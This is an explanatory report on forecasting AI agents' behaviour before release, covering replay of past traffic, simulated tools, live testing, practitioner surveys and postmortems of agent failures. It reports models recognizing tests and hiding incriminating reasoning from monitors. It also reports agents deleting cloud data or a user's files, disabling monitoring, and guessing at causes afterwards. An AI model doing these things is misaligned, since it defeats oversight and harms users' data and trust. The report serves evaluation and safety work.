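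However, a forecast of no change can never warn of a change. OpenAI already had a test that could, using sets of difficult prompts chosen from production because earlier models had handled them badly. Across the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5×. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model passed every prompt, so the test predicted no change. On the other ten, replay was right nine times and the prompts seven, a much smaller lead.

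Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, meaning Williams and colleagues fixed them before seeing the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a revised set on 20 April, after improving the software. They later found errors in the figures for both comparison methods and corrected them after seeing the outcomes. The final comparison with difficult prompts favoured replay (p = 0.047), but they don't treat it as confirmatory because of these corrections.

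Replay can also reveal behaviours that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of replayed responses would have detected it before that release. But this is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

### Checking the replay itself

A forecast can be wrong because users' requests changed or because the replay differs from the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Because the requests and the model were the same, any gap beyond chance came from the replay. The replay was the main source of the largest errors, and without its contribution the worst error would have been about 2.5×. The team suspects this happened because the replay generated responses with different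 software from the live service, which the team has since fixed.

A shop can run this check before it has a new model to test. If its current agent wrongly refuses 4% of refunds in service but 8% in a replay of the same requests, the replay overstates the rate by a factor of two. The shop could then compare the new model's replay with the current model's replay instead of its live record, hoping that the same bias affects both replays. The benefit may be modest, since scaling the study's 27 forecasts for disallowed content in this way lowers the median error only from about 1.55× to 1.4×.

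The replay software also has to stay the same between the forecast and the check. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check its ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software too much in the meantime.

### Tool responses that nobody recorded

Agents are harder to replay than models that only write text, because agents also take actions. Suppose the old refund agent looked up the order and the return policy, and the log contains both results. The new agent starts by looking up the customer's earlier returns. The old agent never made that call, so the log doesn't contain its result. The shop can't safely connect the new agent to its live tools either, because the agent might issue a second refund for a case that closed months ago.

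Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the missing responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and replayed work originally done by GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 played the tools, with four aids:

- **The original run.** If the new agent repeats an old call, it can get the old result, including any outage that occurred that day.
- **A copy of the code from the time of the task.** The simulator can run commands there and return the real output.
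- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** These show what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up without changing them.

In a test of realism, a GPT-5.4 judge was shown the same opening with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked to pick the real one. A judge that can't tell them apart should pick the simulated one half the time. GPT-5.4 picked it in 11.6% of cases without the four aids and 49.5% with them.

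That result shows that the simulated runs look real to one judge, but a response can look real and still be wrong. If the simulator invents an order record with a plausible but wrong price, the replay introduces a silent fault. The judge and the simulator were also the same model, and the researchers had tuned the prompts for both over eight rounds. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated run won 42% of the time in the GPT-5.6 Sol replay and 42.6% of the time in the GPT-6 Astra replay.

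The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the original runs. This is useful evidence, but only for the easiest case, because an agent that behaves like the original can reuse more of the recorded results. The study doesn't compare its forecast for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent with that agent's behaviour after release.

OpenAI came closer to such a check with GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay predicted more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored the model's use inside the company. But some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on the old model's traffic.

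OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two agents on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. It flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, a drop of 53%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the flags are independent. Some of the drop may be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there.

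### Whether the model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A refund agent might check every rule when a request looks like a test but skip some for a real customer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

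Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a run came from a test or from production. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Source of the runs | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or monitoring |
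|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |

Replayed chats were about as hard for the detector to recognize as real ones, while ordinary tests were easy to recognize. The detector seemed to rely on simple clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The SWE-bench row shows why the three measures differ, because the detector recognized every run as a test but the model solving the tasks never wrote that it was in an alignment test.

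These replay figures are for chat, and the results for agents are less reassuring. In the replay of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra may be more suspicious in general, or it may have noticed flaws in the simulated tools. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That count may still include tasks where a model noticed the test but didn't mention it.

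### What past conversations leave out

The forecasts cover unwanted behaviour, not task success. A refund agent could be honest and polite in every replayed conversation and still refund the wrong amount. A shop could also grade replayed responses for correctness, and it would need fewer responses to do so, because ordinary mistakes are much more common than the behaviours OpenAI tracked. With 3,000 replayed requests and a success rate near 80%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. But nobody has shown that success in a replay predicts an agent's success after release as well as these forecasts predict misbehaviour.

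Measuring very rare failures takes far more data. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month would need 20 months to collect 200,000 conversations, and much of the older traffic would reflect outdated products and policies.

Past traffic also can't contain requests that customers will make only once the new agent is available. If the shop announces that its agent can now arrange repairs, the old logs have no repair requests to replay. Recorded customers also can't respond to what the new agent writes, so if it asks for a photo of the cracked lamp, it won't get one. The shop could have a language model play the customer from that point, but then it would be testing with simulated customers again.

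### Replay without private data

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

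Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× when they used recent production data. Using WildChat, they could also identify which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. An outsider could use this method to spot large differences, but couldn't rely on it to choose between two similar models.

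Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than in the others. The average error across all the misalignment categories was only 3.6×, so the 37-fold figure probably comes from a different kind of average, which a few extreme cases can dominate. WildChat probably does badly here because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled an agent's work. A public collection of agent runs would also need saved copies of the tools and data, which companies may be even less willing to share.

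### Testing on live traffic

Other methods use live requests instead of recorded ones. In a shadow run, the new agent receives a copy of each live request while the old agent continues to serve the customer. In a gradual release, the new agent serves a small share of customers, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. A randomised comparison, often called an A/B test, assigns customers to the old or new agent at random and runs both agents over the same period.

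| Method | Do customers get the new agent? | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | No | How often the new agent misbehaves on past requests | New uses and customers' reactions |
| Shadow run | No | How it handles current requests, and its speed and cost | Customers' reactions and the effects of its actions |
| Gradual release | A growing share | Which problems occur in real use, with limited damage | Whether it is better than the old agent, if the two groups differ |
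| Randomised comparison | A random share | How much it changes success, complaints or cost | Rare failures and outcomes nobody records |

A shadow run has some of the same problems as a replay. The new agent can read live records, but the harness has to block its refunds and simulate the confirmations. Once the two agents write different replies, the customer's next message responds to the old agent's reply.

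The first users in a gradual release often aren't typical. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). With GPT-6 Astra, it first restricted use inside the company, then gave the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports. Problems can surface at each stage, but a model that works well for selected partners may not work as well for everyone else.

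Early stages also include too few requests to reveal uncommon failures. If the shop sends 5% of its 10,000 monthly requests to the new agent for a week, that agent handles about 117. If none goes seriously wrong, the shop can rule out only failure rates above about 2.6%.

A randomised comparison helps separate the effect of a new model from ordinary changes between weeks. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more between weeks under one model than between successive models, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of that. A shop that compares its old agent in April with its new one in May could credit the new model with a change that would have happened anyway. If both agents run in May, the same events affect both. The shop should randomly assign each customer, rather than each message, to an agent, so that someone who writes twice gets the same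 one.

Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 requests for each agent, or 17 days of the shop's traffic split evenly between them. If the shop sends only a tenth of requests to the new agent to limit the damage, the test takes about seven weeks. The shop also has to find out whether each request ended correctly, which may mean paying staff to check.

The shop could measure how well replays predict its own agent's live success by running a replay before each release and a randomised comparison afterwards. This would take many releases, because each one adds only one pair of results. After five releases, even a correlation of 0.8 between replayed and live success would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99.

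## Surveys of practitioners and reports of failures in service

Companies rarely publish how often their agents succeed with real customers. Outsiders learn about agents in production mostly from surveys of developers about how they build and test them, and from accounts that companies and users write after an agent fails.

### Who deploys agents and how they test them

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) draws on 306 survey responses and interviews with 20 teams, gathered between April and November 2025. The researchers found survey respondents through a Berkeley conference and online course, an industry meetup and social media. The main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in a pilot. About half of the systems served a company's own employees.

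Every question was optional, so some of the headline percentages are based on few answers. Only 31 respondents described how they evaluate their agents. Of these, 74% have people check the output, 52% use a language model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules, often in combination. Among the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. Some had good reasons. One team needed months to collect and label its data, and another gives each client different tools, so no single benchmark fits. Feedback on an agent that handles insurance approvals comes late, when a patient's approval stalls or money is lost.

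Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to deployment. In their survey, 11 of 29 respondents (37.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 56%) ranked "core technical performance" as their greatest challenge, but that category covers scalability, response time and computing resources as well as reliability. The interviews support the conclusion better. Seven teams described test sets that covered too little of the work, and five described errors that became more common as tasks grew more complex.

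### How teams deploy agents they don't fully trust

The interviewed teams got their agents into service by limiting the harm a mistake could do. The table adds an example of how each limit might apply to a refund agent.

| Limit | In the study | For a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | An agent writes bug reports but can't change the live system | It recommends refunds and staff issue them |
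| Sandbox | Changes must pass rule-based checks before they reach the live system | It prepares the refund in a copy of the database, and a program checks the amount |
| Restricted tools | An added layer of software hides the details of the production system | Its refund tool takes an order number and works out the amount itself |
| The user's own permissions | The agent can open only what the person using it can open | It can't look up another customer's orders |
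| Few steps | 68% of 60 systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes | After ten steps it hands the case to staff |
| Human review | Experts see all low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest | Staff check every refund it is unsure about, and some others |

With these limits in place, success in production also depends on how well staff review the agent's work. Suppose the refund agent proposes the right decision 80% of the time and staff review every proposal. If they correct nine errors in ten and never overrule a right decision, 98% of customers get the right outcome. If they are rushed and correct only half the errors, 90% do. With the rushed staff, an agent that is right 90% of the time would reach 95%, which is still worse than the weaker agent with careful staff. The agent's benchmark score would predict how many proposals need correcting, but not how many customers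 get the right outcome. Review also takes time. At two minutes each, 10,000 proposals a month take 333 hours.

The study covers only teams that reached a pilot or production, so it can't show how well the limits work. Other teams may have used the same limits and given up. Pan and colleagues describe their figures as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

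### Newer surveys

Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents between February and May 2026 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). Fifteen of the 20 worked at large technology companies. The researchers then asked 80 other builders to rate the findings. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they had no trustworthy signal of whether their agent's work was good. One interviewee said that running the same model and harness twice could produce different scores, so they couldn't tell a flaw in the harness from chance. Another said that public benchmarks stopped being useful as a reference within about three months because developers optimised for them.

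Interviewees also described a problem that Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything". When a provider updates its model, an agent can get better or worse even though its developers haven't changed it. Rules that compensated for an old model's weaknesses can limit a stronger model. One of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study handles this by running old models alongside new ones, because an upgrade can break its workflows.

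Safety rules placed in prompts proved unreliable. In one incident, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost their instructions when their contexts overflowed, and the user's home directory was deleted. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules in software, for example by intercepting tool calls and requiring a person's authorisation. In their survey, 80.8% of respondents rated this as effective. This is the considered opinion of people who build agents, but nobody compared failure rates with and without the practice.

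Developers who use agents are cautious too. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Sixty percent block agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% in the 2025 survey to 47%, though different people answered the two surveys.

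Formal testing seems to be rare among small companies. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies linked to one startup accelerator, out of 50 invited. Only three (11.1%) had structured test sets with automated grading.

The answers also depend on who is asked. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed over 500 technical leaders in late 2025, and the obstacles they reported were integration with other systems (46%), data quality (42%) and managing change (39%). The respondents included executives, who may see budgets and projects more often than failed runs, and Anthropic sells models used in agents. Many people who answer surveys about agents also don't run one. Of the 1,837 engineering and AI leaders surveyed for Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, only 95 had agents live in production.

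### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The model's weights didn't change, and customers who called the models directly through the API weren't affected.

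| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long a model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which Anthropic judged a good trade. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and after more complaints Anthropic made high the default again. A slight average loss can include a large loss on the hardest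 tasks, but Anthropic gives no breakdown by difficulty. For changes that might trade away intelligence, it now plans broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual release.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit are available on later turns. Anthropic's servers also temporarily store a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. Once a session has been idle for an hour, that copy has expired and the conversation needs processing again, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once at that point to reduce the work. Instead, the software dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

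This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only after an hour's pause, and two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal experiment. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic investigated after users reported problems, and took over a week to confirm the cause. It later retested its automated reviewer on the faulty code, this time with access to all the relevant code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer that wider access and moving more staff to the exact version that the public uses.

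Some users regularly return to idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison (2026), a programmer who had 11 of them open at the time, estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in fresh ones. A test that runs every task without a break will not reveal this bug, however many tasks it includes. Replaying past conversations would reveal it only if the replay also reproduced the pause.

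The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude Code sends to the model. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small takes many runs to establish, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show it. Anthropic removed the instruction and now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt.

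Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague, general decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in internal use or testing.

### What the April account leaves open

The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Removing the brevity instruction was an experiment, and the caching bug was an identifiable mistake in the code. But Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions each change affected or how many more tasks failed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decline each explains. None of the three was active between 10 and 16 April, so a real decline in those days would need another cause.

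Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, examined five sessions from a user who had complained. All had run at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. This may well have been a fourth cause, in addition to the three in the April account.

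InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a user, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. In reply, bcherny pointed out that a recent setting hides the model's reasoning from users without reducing it, so less visible reasoning doesn't prove that the model reasoned less. A before-and-after comparison of logs also can't rule out that the work itself had changed.

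### Faults in the servers, August and September 2025

Anthropic had investigated a similar wave of complaints the year before and found a different kind of cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that run its models:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and by the time of the fix about 30% of Claude Code users had had at least one message misrouted.
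- From 25 August, a faulty server setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word or a program an obvious syntax error.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed a hidden compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. An older workaround had been masking it.

The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's benchmarks didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the other two changes, added a check for unexpected characters and promised to run quality tests continuously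 on its production systems.

Those continuous tests suit faults that occur at random, because with enough requests, one will eventually reach a faulty server. They wouldn't find the caching bug of 2026 unless a test session sat idle for an hour. Cheap statistical checks on an API's responses might have detected the faults of 2025, but they would have missed those of 2026, when the API was working normally and the changes were in how Claude Code used it.

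### When a tool or a source fails

In July 2025, a product manager asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent misinterpreted a failed command. The folder was apparently never created, but the agent carried on as if it existed, and each file it moved overwrote the one before. Slashdot reports that only the last file survived. The agent later said the command had "likely failed silently", but this was a guess. Listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have exposed the problem.

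An outdated source contributed to an outage at Amazon's online shop in early 2026. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old internal wiki. The fault was silent because the wiki page loaded normally. Human review didn't catch the error because the engineer trusted the tool's answer.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to Amazon's outages. Amazon calls the cause of this outage "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let one team's error spread too far. It also says no other recent outage involved AI tools. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for.

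### Published causes can be incomplete

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeatedly summarising long conversations lowered accuracy. When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which was risky if interrupted halfway. A bug that made answers switch language affected under 0.25% of sessions.

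The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a security measure in Codex that removed settings some programs need to find their fast mathematical libraries. The programs still ran without reporting an error, but used slower methods. In Fitch's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The faulty version shipped on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI merged a fix on 9 January 2026, the day after Fitch reported the cause. This is Fitch's account, but OpenAI credits Fitch's investigation in its release notes.

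Early explanations can also be too narrow. In a status notice of 9 September 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic reported that a bug affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 was resolved. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the affected models in an update to *Model output quality* (2025).

### Why incident counts aren't failure rates

Several groups have collected enough incidents to report counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026. A generative AI agent took an action in 336 of them, and 81 of those 336 (24%) caused actual harm. This percentage applies only to publicly disclosed events. If harmful events were 20 times as likely as harmless ones to become public, about 1.6% of all such events would be harmful.

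The collections differ in which incidents they include. The 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) come from two public databases that rely on media reports, so they favour events that interest journalists. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 production incidents, 29 of which occurred at the point where a system calls a tool. It includes only incidents with a documented cause and either a visible effect on users or an alert to staff, so a wrong refund that nobody noticed would not qualify.

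Status pages record obvious faults quickly but contain little information about agents. OpenAI's *Codex Github Issues* (2026) shows that a problem on 22 January lasted about half an hour. It doesn't give the cause or the number of tasks that failed.

Counting reports per company would also be misleading, because a company that published nothing would look more reliable than Anthropic, whose two accounts make its failures unusually easy to study. The accounts are most useful as a source of new tests. After the caching bug, for example, a shop could add to its tests a refund conversation in which the customer comes back two hours later with a photo of the broken lamp.
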